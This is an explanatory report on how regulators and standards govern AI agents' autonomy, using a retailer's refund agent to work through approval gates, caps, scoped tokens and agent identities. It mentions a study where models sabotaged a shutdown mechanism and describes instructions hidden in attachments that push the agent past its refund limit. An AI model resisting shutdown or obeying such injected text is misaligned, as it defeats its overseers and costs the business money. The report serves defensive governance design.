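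The framework sets no requirements for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. A federal regulation reproduced by CustomsMobile bars OCC examiners from criticising a bank for "non-compliance" with guidance, although they may cite guidance as an example of sound practice. An examiner therefore could not fault a bank merely for lacking a document that the framework describes, but could object if the bank did not know which accounts its agent could pay from, because that would be unsafe regardless of guidance.

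The framework may carry more weight in practice than its legal status suggests. Banks typically comply closely with such guidance, according to *US bank regulator issues first-ever AI guidance for examiners* (Schroeder, 2026). Knowing what examiners are likely to ask gives a bank good reason to prepare answers.

The framework groups sixteen components under six pillars. The examples below are for an imaginary bank agent, similar to the refund agent, that handles disputed card payments.

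| Pillar | What examiners consider | For the dispute agent, for example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | Which actions the agent may carry out | Crediting a disputed amount, but never closing an account |
| Risk | What happens if an output or action is wrong | A customer misses a rent payment because the agent refused a valid claim |
| Control | What could prevent unauthorised, inappropriate or unsafe actions | A cap in the payment system, and a clerk's approval above it |
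| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable for its use | A named manager who receives the error figures every week |
| Resilience | Whether the bank can contain and recover from a failure while critical services continue | Staff who can take over the queue if a manager suspends the agent |
| Assurance | What evidence shows that the controls still work | An internal audit that attempts a payment above the cap |

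Human review belongs to both Control and Oversight, because a clerk who approves a payment can prevent a mistake and becomes partly answerable for the payment. Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that a human on the loop needs the "practical ability to intervene" as well as the authority. An employee who watches hundreds of payments a minute scroll past would not have that ability. The level of human involvement may depend on the volume of work as well as on consequences, autonomy and reversibility.

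### The statement of permitted use

Under the Purpose pillar, a bank may document what an agent is for before deployment and again after a material change. Morrison Foerster list six matters that the statement may cover. For the dispute agent, it might read as follows:

- What the agent is designed to do: assess disputes over card purchases.
- What it is not designed to do: investigate identity theft.
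- Who or what may start it: a customer in the bank's app, but no other agent.
- Which data and systems it may access: that customer's card transactions and past disputes.
- Which actions it may take: ask the shop for evidence, and provisionally credit up to 100 dollars.
- When a person must review or suspend it: review for any larger claim, and suspension if credits exceed 20,000 dollars in a day.

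This is close to a full scope of autonomy and is more specific than the application scope in NIST's Map 3.3. The last entry is particularly useful because the bank decides what should trigger a suspension before anyone has an interest in keeping a failing agent running. The OCC does not supply the figures, and a statement such as "review where appropriate" would be of little use to the bank's staff or an examiner.

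### Classifying risk by what the agent can do

A bank may then classify the use by risk. Morrison Foerster's factors are the consequence of the decision, its reversibility, the effect on customers and finances, autonomy, the sensitivity of the data, explainability, provenance, the scope of the agent's permissions and its links with other systems. Technical sophistication is not among them. The OCC says, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting.

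Suppose a bank uses a short program that pays a 2,000-dollar invoice whenever the invoice number matches a purchase order. If a supplier's faulty software sends the same invoice 300 times and the program does not check for duplicates, the bank pays out 600,000 dollars, even though anyone could understand the program. By contrast, a mistake by a model that drafts memos would stay in the memo until a colleague read it.

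The comparison depends on the drafting model staying within its limits. If employees sent its drafts to customers unread, its mistakes would have effects outside the bank too. The April guidance covers neither system, because its definition of a model excludes deterministic rules like the program's and it does not apply to generative systems like the drafting model. A bank that looked for risky systems only in its list of "models" could therefore miss both.

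The framework also includes an example method for sorting uses into defined risk tiers. A bank can use its own classification instead. The OCC's general principle is that uses with more serious consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more direct human oversight and more independent validation.

The dispute agent could move up such a scale without any change to its model. If it only drafts recommendations, a clerk can catch a mistake before it reaches the customer. If it can credit money provisionally, it has more autonomy, but the bank can usually take the money back. If it can also reject claims and close cases, a customer who is owed money may give up without getting it, so the bank has reason to control this version most tightly.

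State agencies also supervise about 79% of US banks, and in September 2026 their umbrella group published its own questions, document requests and risk tiers for inspecting AI (Pape, 2026, *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI*). As with autonomy levels, a tier number from a bank therefore means little unless the bank also names the scheme.

### Singapore's limits before deployment

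Singapore's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* is written for organisations across sectors. Baker McKenzie's *Singapore Governance Framework for Agentic AI Launched* (2026) lists the framework's four parts as assessing and bounding risks upfront, making humans meaningfully accountable, implementing technical controls and processes, and enabling end users to take responsibility.

Bounding the risks includes limiting the agent's autonomy and its access to tools and data before it starts work. The retailer could, for instance, connect the refund agent to a payment tool that returns money only to the card the customer used. It could also make the agent follow a fixed procedure instead of planning its own. Each tool the retailer withholds leaves fewer actions for people to review. For example, nobody needs to approve a change of payee if the agent cannot make one. The drawback is that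 a customer whose card has expired must wait for a clerk.

Checkpoints for human approval deal with the remaining actions. The retailer might require a clerk's approval for any refund above 100 dollars and for any claim without a photograph. It would have to choose these checkpoints itself, and they can only cover situations it has foreseen.

Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains that compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do. A retailer that ignored the framework would still be responsible if its agent sent one customer's address to another. Adding a human checkpoint would not necessarily make accountability meaningful, since a clerk with ten seconds to review each request might take the blame for decisions they had little control over.

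### Who decides that an action needs a human?

The three regimes give different parties the decision, and only the EU's will be binding.

| Regime | Who decides | Who can object |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, for high-risk systems | The provider identifies the oversight measures, and the deployer assigns people and can add checks | Public authorities, once the duties apply |
| OCC framework | The bank | Examiners, if the bank breaks the law or acts unsafely |
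| Singapore's framework | The organisation that deploys the agent | Nobody under the framework itself, but courts and regulators under other laws |

The AI Act itself sets the human review required for one kind of high-risk system. When a system identifies people remotely from biometric data, such as their faces, the deployer may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in some law enforcement, migration and border uses. For other high-risk systems, the provider first decides how much human oversight is needed. This takes part of the decision away from the deployer, which would save money by removing its reviewers. But the provider may want to advertise how little supervision its agent needs, and it knows less than the deployer about the people the agent will affect.

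The OCC leaves the choice to the bank, which knows its customers and systems, but an examiner who has no stake in the savings can question that choice. Singapore's approach relies more on the organisation's own judgement. A regulator could also decide when a person must approve an action, as Utah has in its staged pilot of AI prescribing.

None of the three prohibits letting the agent decide when to ask for approval. In the EU, the provider of a high-risk system would have to show that oversight remained effective when the agent failed to recognise a serious case. A fixed rule in the payment system would be easier to defend, because it does not depend on the agent's judgement.

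The refund agent is neither high-risk under the AI Act nor run by a bank, so none of these regimes requires a person to approve a refund, whether it is for 50 dollars or 500. The retailer decides which refunds need approval. But if consumer law entitles the customer with the broken lamp to a refund, the agent's refusal does not remove that right, even if a clerk reviewed it.

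## Which decisions do the standards leave to the organisation?

NIST's AI Risk Management Framework (AI RMF) and ISO/IEC 42001 leave almost every decision about what an agent may do on its own to the organisation that uses it. The table lists nine of these decisions. For seven of them, at least one document calls for a process, such as writing down a risk tolerance or holding reviews at planned intervals. Neither mentions how authority passes to sub-agents (helpers an agent starts) or how to count many small actions. Neither gives a numerical threshold for any of the nine decisions.

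| Decision | AI RMF | ISO/IEC 42001 |
|---|---|---|
| How much risk is tolerable | Process: document the tolerance (Map 1.5) | Process: set criteria for acceptable risk (6.1.1) |
| Which actions need approval | Process for human oversight in general (Map 3.5) | Process for responsible use (A.9.2), with approvals and oversight in the guidance |
| What evidence permits more freedom | Topic in part: a decision on whether to deploy (Manage 1.1), but nothing on widening | Process: reassess significant changes (8.2, 8.4) |
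| What triggers less freedom | Process for switching off a system that departs from its intended use (Manage 2.4) | Process: correct failures to meet a requirement (10.2) |
| How often to review | Process: choose a frequency (Govern 1.5) | Process: review at planned intervals (8.2, 9.2, 9.3) |
| Who may approve a change | Process: assign roles (Govern 2.1) and manage changes (Manage 4.1) | Process: designated managers approve the risk treatment plan (6.1.3) |
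| How authority passes to sub-agents | Not named | Not named. A.10.2 divides duties between organisations, not between agents |
| How to count many small actions | Not named | Not named |
| What to do when the supplier changes the model | Process: monitor third-party resources and pre-trained models (Manage 3.1, 3.2) | Process: reassess if the change is significant (8.2), and monitor suppliers (A.10.3) |

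### Processes without figures

An organisation can follow a process faithfully and still choose a poor limit. The standards also leave it to decide who may approve a change to that limit. NIST says executives should take responsibility for decisions about AI risk (Govern 2.3), and ISO/IEC 42001 requires designated managers to approve the treatment plan. Advisera's *ISO 42001 Requirements* explains that clause 6.3 of the ISO/IEC standard, "Planning of changes", concerns changes to the management system itself. The online retailer could therefore authorise its head of customer service to raise the refund agent's cap from 50 dollars to 200, even though that manager spends less on clerks whenever the cap goes up.

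The wording on suppliers also leaves a gap for organisations that buy finished agents. Manage 3.2 covers the monitoring of pre-trained models "which are used for development". A retailer that buys a finished agent develops nothing, so it might conclude that monitoring the model is the supplier's job. Govern 6.2 covers contingency plans for failures in high-risk third-party systems, but a new model that works as advertised has not failed, even if it applies the returns policy more generously than the old one did.

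The two missing topics matter because agents make both situations common. If the refund agent starts a helper to translate a customer's letter, the helper could inherit access to the payment system. Payments too small for anyone to list as a risk can also add up to a large sum. Under Map 5.1, the retailer should estimate the likelihood and size of each impact it has identified, but this includes the total only if someone has identified it as an impact.

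Others have found similar gaps in the standards. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) concludes that no current framework sets mandatory thresholds for human approval of actions with serious, hard-to-reverse consequences, such as financial transactions and changes to login credentials. The Responsible AI Institute's *Are Today's Governance Frameworks Ready for Agentic AI?* says the frameworks leave out autonomy levels, delegation and "autonomy drift" (a gradual change in how a system operates), among other things. The institute sells services that fill these gaps, so it has an interest in finding them, but the texts of the two standards support its points on levels and delegation. It overstates the point about drift, since both standards call for monitoring, although neither gives a figure for how much drift is too much.

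Help Net Security's *How to use NIST and ISO frameworks to govern AI agents* takes the opposite view, that the two frameworks "already provide the structure needed" and the hard part is applying them. It recommends treating each agent as an identity with an owner, a purpose, limited access and an end date. But some of its advice goes beyond both frameworks, including the rule that an agent's authority must always be narrower than that of the person it supports. The disagreement is therefore smaller than it looks, because although the frameworks provide the structure, somebody still has to supply the rules and figures that go into it.

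### How often should the retailer review its agent?

The retailer might review the refund agent every January, to match the yearly surveillance audit that comes with a certificate.

AI models change much faster than that. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, measures their "time horizon", which is the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, found that time horizons on METR's largely software-based tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, the growth over a year is

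2^(12/3.6) ≈ 10.

The length of task that the best models complete half the time would grow from ten hours to a hundred between one January review and the next. Between quarterly reviews, it would grow about 1.8 times.

The rate is itself an estimate. When METR changed its set of tasks in January 2026, its figure for the doubling time since 2024 fell from 109 days to 89 (*Time Horizon 1.1*, 2026), which raised the implied growth over a year from about 10 times to about 17. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take to do the tasks and found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less certain, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3. A model with a reported horizon of ten hours might have a true horizon as short as about four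 hours or as long as 23.

The retailer can still draw some conclusions from this trend. Test results go out of date quickly if the supplier keeps replacing the model, since last January's results may describe a model that no longer runs the agent. Even if the retailer keeps the same model, customers can use newer ones to write claims, and fraudsters can use them to fake a photograph of a broken lamp. A restriction that made sense a year ago may also have become needlessly strict.

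The trend compares successive models, so it does not imply that the retailer's own agent becomes ten times more capable in a year. An agent whose model stays the same gains nothing from it. The trend also gives no error rate for refunds, which take a clerk minutes. A refund agent that succeeded half the time would be useless, and METR does not publish a horizon for 99% success. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that measuring one would take many more tasks, most of them very short, and that the results would be far more sensitive to flaws in the tasks.

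Gains on tasks with checkable answers may also carry over poorly to other work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations and its staff judged none of the evaluations useful. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026) compares task lengths estimated from METR's chart with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google. At 80% success, the estimates were 33 times the length OpenAI had found in its own work and 41 times the length Google had found.

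The retailer can set the review interval more sensibly by estimating how much could go wrong between reviews than by matching it to the 3.6-month doubling time. Doubling a model's capability is not the same as doubling its risk, because a better model may make fewer mistakes.

The retailer makes 5,000 refunds a month, averaging 40 dollars, and 0.5% of them are wrong. If the supplier replaces the model and the error rate rises to 1%, the retailer loses an extra 1,000 dollars a month until somebody notices. With only an annual review, it could lose 12,000 dollars, or 6,000 on average if the replacement is equally likely to come at any time of year. With quarterly reviews, the maximum loss is 3,000 dollars and the average is 1,500. Testing the new model before it goes live would prevent most of the loss under either schedule.

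The retailer also needs scheduled reviews, because fraudsters can improve their methods without causing any event that would prompt a review. ISO/IEC 42001 already calls for both kinds of review, so a company with an annual audit doesn't have to wait for it to review its agent. Help Net Security argues that permissions should be "revocable in real time, not reviewed quarterly". Fast revocation limits the damage once someone has spotted a problem, but the retailer still has to check whether 50 dollars is the right cap.

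### The case for leaving the decisions open

The most familiar argument for leaving decisions to the organisation is that sectors differ. This is a good reason to leave amounts open, but a much weaker reason to leave out rules that different businesses could share. Suitable amounts vary even within retail. A cap of 50 dollars would let an agent refund every order at a shop that sells phone cases and almost none at a jeweller's. But both shops could follow the rule that an agent never refunds more than the customer paid, and both could count payments by order as well as individually.

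Fixed thresholds also go out of date. Suppose a standard in March 2025 had limited agents to an hour of unsupervised work because the best models then failed about half of all tasks of that length. By November 2026, as Kinniment and colleagues report, public models had reached horizons of up to 27 hours, so the reason for the limit would no longer have held. ISO and NIST would have struggled to update the limit in time, given that NIST is still revising a framework from January 2023. This problem mainly affects thresholds that depend on what models can do. A wrong refund of 200 dollars costs the retailer 200 dollars whichever model issues it, so a limit on losses needs revising only when prices or the retailer's finances change.

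The last argument is that organisations adopt voluntary standards more readily when the standards are flexible. Trade associations asked NIST for non-prescriptive guidance on agents, and Wallsten and Oh Lam point out that compliance costs fall harder on smaller firms. If a standard required a person to approve every refund above 50 dollars within an hour, day and night, a shop would have to staff the queue for 168 hours a week, which takes more than four full-time clerks. A large retailer may already have that many, but a shop with one clerk would have to give up either the agent or the standard. Much depends on how the rule is written, however. Without the time limit, the clerk could deal with the night's claims in the morning.

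### The case against

An organisation that sets its own limits can also move them. If wrong refunds cost the retailer 1,400 dollars in a month and its tolerance is 1,000, it can raise the tolerance to 1,500 and report that the agent is within its limit. An independent reviewer might object, but Measure 1.3 allows the reviewers to be internal experts who did not develop the system. Such self-set limits could have had legal value in Colorado. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) notes that the state's original AI Act recognised both standards as a basis for an affirmative defence, a legal argument that can spare a defendant from liability, but that the state repealed and replaced the law in 2026.

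The problem remains even with an outside assessment if the assessed company controls the evidence. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic could redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. It said it did this to avoid helping other AI developers. METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose that it had relied on redacted material. The assessment was not an audit against either standard, but a business partner would be in a similar position to the report's readers if a retailer showed it a certificate and withheld the risk assessment.

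An accurate certificate can still mislead people about how much an AI agent may do on its own. Suppose an online marketplace lets sellers connect their own refund agents if they hold an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate. The certificate confirms only that each seller has a management system, but the marketplace's managers may believe it screens out agents with excessive freedom. A mandatory cap would solve this but would bring the inflexibility described above. A less restrictive remedy would be for each seller to state its agent's cap, daily total and last review date beside the certificate.

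The results of different organisations are also hard to compare. One retailer reports that 0.5% of its agent's decisions are wrong, and another reports 1%. The first counts only refunds that its accounts department later reversed. The second has clerks recheck a random sample and also counts valid claims that the agent refused, so its agent may well be the better one. Requiring both to stay below 1% would reward the retailer that checks less thoroughly. This is a stronger argument for common definitions and methods of measurement than for common limits, and a standard could prescribe the definitions and methods while letting each organisation set its own limits.

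None of these arguments establishes that following either standard reduces harm. They rest on reasoning and examples, not on a comparison between organisations that follow a standard and similar ones that do not. Even that comparison could mislead, because careful organisations are more likely to adopt a standard. Recorded errors might also rise after adoption. A retailer that starts rechecking a sample of refunds will find mistakes it used to miss, even if its agent makes fewer.

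### Berkeley's profile for agents

The Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, has made the most thorough attempt to fill the gaps. Its earlier *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models* (Barrett, Newman and colleagues, 2025) covered the models themselves. Its *Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile*, published in February 2026, adds guidance on agents to the outcomes in the AI RMF.

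The profile defines six autonomy levels, from L0 (direct human control) to L5 (the user only observes), according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight* (2026). Agents at L4 and L5 need extra safeguards, including emergency shutdown and full activity logs. Oversight has three tiers. Software monitors routine actions, people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical cases.

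The profile recommends checkpoints under Map 3.5 for deciding which actions need approval. According to Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* (2026), a checkpoint can follow a set period of unsupervised activity, a set number of API calls (requests to other software) or a request outside the agent's scope. The profile also recommends restricting an agent through automatic shutdown when it tries to access systems or data outside its scope or crosses a risk threshold. The shutdown can be partial, so the retailer could cut off payments but let the agent keep answering questions about delivery. The organisation should find the root cause and decide what to fix before switching the agent back on.

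This is much more specific than either standard. But neither article gives figures for the minutes, calls or risk thresholds, so the retailer would probably have to choose those itself.

Where the profile does set a firm rule, the rule doesn't suit every agent. PPC Land reports that, under the profile, a person should approve any external-facing communication, to guard against misinformation. This makes more sense for an agent that publishes news than for the refund agent, which sends about two messages per claim, or 10,000 a month for 5,000 refunds. A clerk who spent 30 seconds on each message would need about 83 hours a month, mostly to approve notes saying that the money is on its way.

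Stanford Law School's article calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents but argues that its checkpoints come too late. An agent may search, call other software and delegate a task within a single cycle, so it has made the important decisions by the time it reaches the threshold. The article favours approval gates and promotes a catalogue of 48 controls that includes such a gate.

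The objection is right about thresholds that only count calls. If the checkpoint comes after 50 calls and the refund agent pays on the twelfth, nobody has reviewed the payment. According to PPC Land, the profile also recommends mandatory human review of high-risk actions and checks on an agent's plan before it acts. The retailer can use both kinds of control. A gate on payments stops a single large mistake, and a limit on calls catches an agent stuck in a loop, whose individual steps would each pass the gate.

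The article's point about sub-agents is harder to answer. Shutting down an agent does not stop the sub-agents it has started or revoke the access keys it has handed out. The profile recommends securing how agents delegate and dividing complex tasks, to limit the damage one compromised agent can do. The critic wants the shutdown to stop every sub-agent too. The profile also cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100, which is a reason to put the switch where the agent cannot reach it, such as in the payment system.

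The centre acknowledges that scales of autonomy are inconsistent, that many techniques for measuring risk are immature, and that managing agents takes more resources than managing general-purpose models. It also expects competitive pressure to lead some companies to neglect managing agents. Because the profile is voluntary, it can do little to prevent this, and the companies under the most pressure may be the least likely to use it.

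### Other proposals

Several researchers have worked on individual gaps. *Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) deals with agents that run for months without a person present. The agent's owner gives it a long-lived "standing delegation", which can only create short-lived permissions, each for one round of work. Before each round, the agent's software fetches the rules currently in force. If the retailer lowered the refund cap at five in the afternoon, the new cap would apply to that night's claims, and the previous night's permission would already have expired. The design makes changes of scope take effect quickly, but leaves the choice of cap to the owner.

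*AI Security Priorities* (2026) says that a version of the AI RMF for agents would need explicit limits on autonomy and assessments that follow the whole sequence of an agent's steps, which would help with small actions that add up. That version would also need responses chosen in advance for when an agent crosses a threshold, such as containing it, reducing its privileges or undoing its actions. A retailer could adopt all of this without waiting for NIST.

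The most prescriptive of these proposals would take some decisions away from the organisation. *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents* (2025) suggests using a model's internal workings to measure its "agency", meaning how rigid its preferences are, how independently it operates and how persistently it pursues goals. Regulators could then require tests, limit agency in each field of use and cap it overall, and insurers could base their premiums on the measurements.

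Such a measure would make models easier to compare, but it would leave out much of what matters to the retailer. A model with flexible preferences and little persistence can still pay the wrong customer if it has access to the payment system. Also, if the retailer rents the model and cannot inspect its internals, it would have to rely on the supplier's measurement and ask for a new one whenever the supplier changed the model.

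## How is an agent's first scope of action set?

The standards don't set limits, so the online retailer has to choose its own. It can do this in eight steps: state the agent's purpose, list every action its tools allow, rate each action by consequence and reversibility, remove actions the purpose doesn't require, decide which of the rest need approval, set caps, name an owner and record the result. The refund figures below are illustrative.

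### From a purpose to a list of actions

An agent's purpose has to be narrow enough to rule out some tools. "Handle customer service" would justify almost any tool, but "settle claims from private customers in one country for goods that arrived damaged or faulty" gives the retailer a reason to leave out tools for vouchers and address changes.

The retailer then lists what the agent could do, including actions nobody expects. AWS's *Four security principles for agentic AI systems* points out that an agent plans its own sequence of actions, while ordinary software carries out fixed instructions. NIST's *Back to the Future*, a 2026 post on agents and computer access, warns that an agent with broad access may use unexpected tools or data and end up deleting an entire dataset. The list should therefore come from the tools' documentation and access rights, not from a description of the agent's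 job.

One tool can allow many actions. The refund agent can use the messaging tool to ask for a photograph, but also to promise money, refuse a claim or ask for a password. NIST singles out password requests because an agent that obtains a person's login details can impersonate that person.

| Action the tools allow | What could go wrong | Can the retailer undo it? | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|
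| Read the order behind a claim | The agent reveals an address or a purchase | No, once the data is out | Keep, for that order only |
| Search all customers' orders | One customer's data reaches another | No | Remove |
| Change a delivery address | A parcel goes to a thief | Only before dispatch | Remove |
| Ask for evidence or confirm a payment | A false promise, or a message to the wrong person | No | Keep, with a fixed recipient |
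| Refuse a claim | A customer loses money the retailer owes | Yes, if the customer complains | A clerk decides |
| Refund the card used for the purchase | The retailer pays an invalid claim | Sometimes, with effort | Keep, with a gate and caps |
| Refund a different card | A fraudster collects the money | Rarely | Remove |
| Issue a voucher | The customer gets an undeserved discount | Yes, until the customer spends it | Remove |
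| Start helper agents | A helper inherits access to payments | Partly | Remove |

Vouchers are cheap and easy to cancel, but the agent doesn't need them for its purpose, so the retailer excludes them too. Reversibility depends on the system. Zheng and colleagues count a coding agent's changes as reversible when it saves them to a store that keeps earlier versions, but not an agent's commands to a chemical plant. The retailer should also consider whether anyone would notice a mistake in time. It can correct an address only until the parcel leaves, and the customer might not complain until a week later.

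### When is a clerk's approval worth its cost?

Suppose that a refund is wrong with probability p and that a wrong refund loses the retailer an amount L. Without review, the expected loss per refund is pL. A clerk who costs c per case and catches a share d of the errors reduces the expected loss to p(1 − d)L but adds the cost c. Review therefore pays when

p × d × L > c, or L > c / (p × d).

If a clerk costs 30 dollars an hour and takes three minutes per case, the cost of a review (c) is 1.50 dollars. If 0.5% of refunds are wrong (p) and the clerk catches 60% of those errors (d), review saves more than it costs only for refunds above 1.50 / (0.005 × 0.6) = 500 dollars. Reviewing an average refund of 40 dollars would cost 1.50 dollars and save 12 cents on average.

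The threshold doubles to 1,000 dollars if the retailer can recover half of each wrong refund, or if the clerk catches only 30% of errors. A clerk's attention tends to fall as requests increase, so requiring approval for small refunds can make the clerk miss more errors in large ones. NIST compares this to an attack in which criminals keep sending someone login prompts until the person approves one to make the prompts stop.

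The retailer also has to estimate p. It could first run the agent as an adviser, with clerks making every decision, and count how often the agent would have been wrong. Zheng and colleagues think this start could work even for ExxonMobil's drilling-data agent, which the company allows to act under supervision. They suggest that an organisation could build confidence and improve its means of reversing actions before moving up a level.

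A trial gives only a rough estimate of the agent's error rate, however. If the agent was wrong in five of 1,000 claims, its true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2% to 1.2%. The threshold would be 1,250 dollars at 0.2% and about 208 dollars at 1.2%. A cautious retailer would start near the bottom of that range, with a gate at 200 dollars.

Suppose that 150 of the retailer's 5,000 monthly refunds exceed 200 dollars, averaging 400 dollars each. Reviewing them costs 225 dollars a month. If the true error rate is 0.5%, review saves 180 dollars, so the low gate costs the retailer a net 45 dollars a month. If the true rate is 1.2%, review saves 432 dollars, a net gain of 207. The low gate therefore protects the retailer, at a small cost, in case the trial understated the error rate.

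But it doesn't guarantee that the retailer stays within its tolerance of 1,000 dollars a month in wrong refunds. At an error rate of 0.5%, the expected loss with the gate is 820 dollars. At 1.2%, the retailer would lose 1,680 dollars on just the small refunds that no clerk sees. The formula shows only whether review is worth the money, so the retailer has to check the total loss separately.

### Where the rule fails

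The formula needs a price for L, and some harms have none. If the agent sends a customer's new address to an abusive former partner, no payment can put that right. The retailer could assign the disclosure a cost of 10,000 dollars and a probability of one in a million, but a clerk's check would then be worth less than a cent. It makes more sense to prevent the message altogether, using software that compares the recipient with the order. This costs almost nothing per message, and fatigue does not affect it.

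Errors can also occur together. An error rate of 0.5% might mean 25 scattered mistakes a month, or that the agent works perfectly for 199 days and then, after a faulty update, gets every refund wrong on the 200th. The average loss is the same, but the retailer would lose about 6,700 dollars on the bad day. The agent and its reviewer can also make the same mistake, which lowers d, especially if the reviewer is a second AI model. Reid and colleagues cite a study of more than 350 models in which, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60% of the time.

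When the agent wrongly refuses a claim, the customer bears the loss and the retailer keeps the money, so reviewing refusals never pays if L includes only the retailer's losses. If L also includes the customer's loss, 10% of refusals are wrong and the average claim is 40 dollars, review saves 0.10 × 0.6 × 40 = 2.40 dollars per refusal, which is more than it costs. This is the reason for sending every refusal to a clerk, but doing so is expensive. If one claim in five is invalid, a retailer that pays 5,000 refunds a month has about 1,250 refusals to check, which takes more than 62 hours.

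Deliberate manipulation is the hardest case, because the average value of p no longer applies. A fraudster who finds that the agent accepts a certain kind of faked photograph will use it again, always for an amount just under the gate. For those claims p is close to 1, and reviewing any refund above 2.50 dollars would save more than it costs. The retailer cannot tell in advance which claims they are, but it can limit the damage with caps and have clerks check a random sample of small refunds.

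### Caps and an owner

The retailer can set a cap without estimating p, based on how much it could afford to lose before somebody notices. Refunds that need no approval come to about 140,000 dollars a month, or just under 200 an hour. A cap of 1,000 dollars in any hour leaves room for a busy afternoon and limits the loss from a sudden failure to the amount the retailer tolerates in a month. Once payments reach the cap, they stop until a supervisor checks them. A slower failure could stay under that cap and still cost up to 24,000 dollars in a day, so the retailer adds a daily cap of 8,000.

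A delay before payment gives people time to act on what they notice. Reid and colleagues recommend such a clearance period for deals between organisations, and it works for refunds too. If the payment system holds each refund for two hours, a supervisor who spots a run of odd claims can cancel the refunds. The customer should receive confirmation only after the money has left.

The agent also needs an owner. Surace, a commentator quoted in Enterprise Security Tech, says that "every agent should have a human owner" who signs off on what it can do and which systems it can access. At the retailer, the owner could be the refunds manager, with a named deputy for nights and holidays. The owner can pause the agent at any time, but the finance director has to approve any increase in its limits, to avoid a conflict of interest.

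### Written instructions and enforced limits

Suppose the retailer writes in the agent's instructions that it must never refund more than 200 dollars without approval. The model's output depends on both that sentence and the customer's letter. The model will usually comply, but a long exchange, or an instruction hidden in an attachment, may lead it to request a 400-dollar refund without approval. If nothing else limits refunds, the retailer will pay it.

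An enforced limit sits outside the model. The agent sends the payment system an order number and an amount. Ordinary software looks up the order, adds any earlier refunds, compares the total with the limit, and either pays or puts the request in a clerk's queue. This software never processes the customer's letter, so nothing in the letter can influence it. The agent must also be unable to change the limit or mark its own request as approved.

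Instructions can be a weak safeguard. Reid and colleagues report a test in which models that summarised meetings for several parties leaked private information roughly 40% of the time, even though their instructions explicitly covered privacy. Summarising meetings is a different task from settling refunds, and newer models may do better, but even a tenth of that rate would be far too high for an agent that sends 10,000 messages a month.

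The digital identity company SpruceID compares hidden instructions to the fake faces that people hold up to face recognition cameras. The cameras' designers expect such attacks and use several layers of protection. Similarly, an enforced boundary limits what an agent can do even after an attacker has manipulated its reasoning.

The retailer can apply the same idea to personal data. In one design that Reid and colleagues describe, an agent works only with placeholders, and separate software fills in the real values after checking that the recipient may have them. The refund agent could write a whole letter without receiving the customer's name or address, so it could not leak them.

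Enforced limits cannot replace judgement, though. A reader commenting on NIST's post objects that permissions control what an agent can reach, but not what it does within those limits. The payment system can check the lamp's price, but not whether the photograph shows a broken lamp. The retailer still needs to tell the agent how to assess evidence and when to be generous, but software should enforce any rule about an amount, a recipient, an order or a time.

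Enforced limits are also easier to test. Reid and colleagues recommend an exercise in which testers take the place of the model and try to break out of its restrictions. A tester could send the payment system a request for 201 dollars, then two requests for 150 dollars on the same order. If the system pays the 201 dollars or the second 150 without involving a clerk, the limit does not work, however well the model behaves.

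### Why an agent should not borrow a login

The quickest way to connect the refund agent is to give it a clerk's username and password. NIST reports that sharing credentials with agents has become common, but advises against it. If the agent signs in as a clerk called Maria, every refund it pays is recorded as hers, so nobody can prove which of them made a disputed payment. The agent can also do anything else Maria is allowed to do, such as change addresses, and the retailer cannot lock it out without locking her out too.

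NIST recommends giving each agent its own identifier, credentials and permissions, tied to the person or system that operates it. The Coalition for Secure AI's *Agentic Identity and Access Management* (2026) also calls for distinct identities, each of which someone creates, keeps up to date and eventually retires. Reid and colleagues would give each running copy of an agent its own identity. If the retailer runs 20 copies and one behaves strangely, the log should show which one.

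Employees who run an agent on their own computer create the same problem, because the agent usually works under their account. NIST suggests confining such an agent to a sandbox, a closed-off area where it can run code without reaching the rest of the machine.

An agent with its own identity still needs narrow permissions, because the identity shows who acted but does not make the agent safe. Enterprise Security Tech describes a scenario in which an attacker takes over an agent with excessive permissions, and the payments the agent approves look legitimate in the logs.

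### Permissions that expire with the task

Software usually proves its permissions with a key or token, a string of characters that it presents with each request. Many are "bearer" tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. NIST warns that people often leave keys and tokens unprotected in configuration files and logs, and that some keys give access to a whole service and stay valid for a long time.

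The alternative is a token for one job. When a customer opens a claim for a lamp, an authorisation server (a program that issues permissions) could give the agent a token with these terms:

- it covers this claim and this order, and no others;
- it allows the agent to read the order and request one refund, up to the price paid;
- only the order database and the payment system accept it;
- it expires after 30 minutes.

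A thief who copied this token from a log could at most trigger one refund to the original buyer's card within half an hour. With a permanent key to the payment system, the thief could keep going until somebody noticed. The retailer can reduce the risk further with Demonstrated Proof-of-Possession, which makes a token work only with a secret that the rightful holder keeps.

Expiry also keeps limits up to date, because each new token carries the limits then in force.

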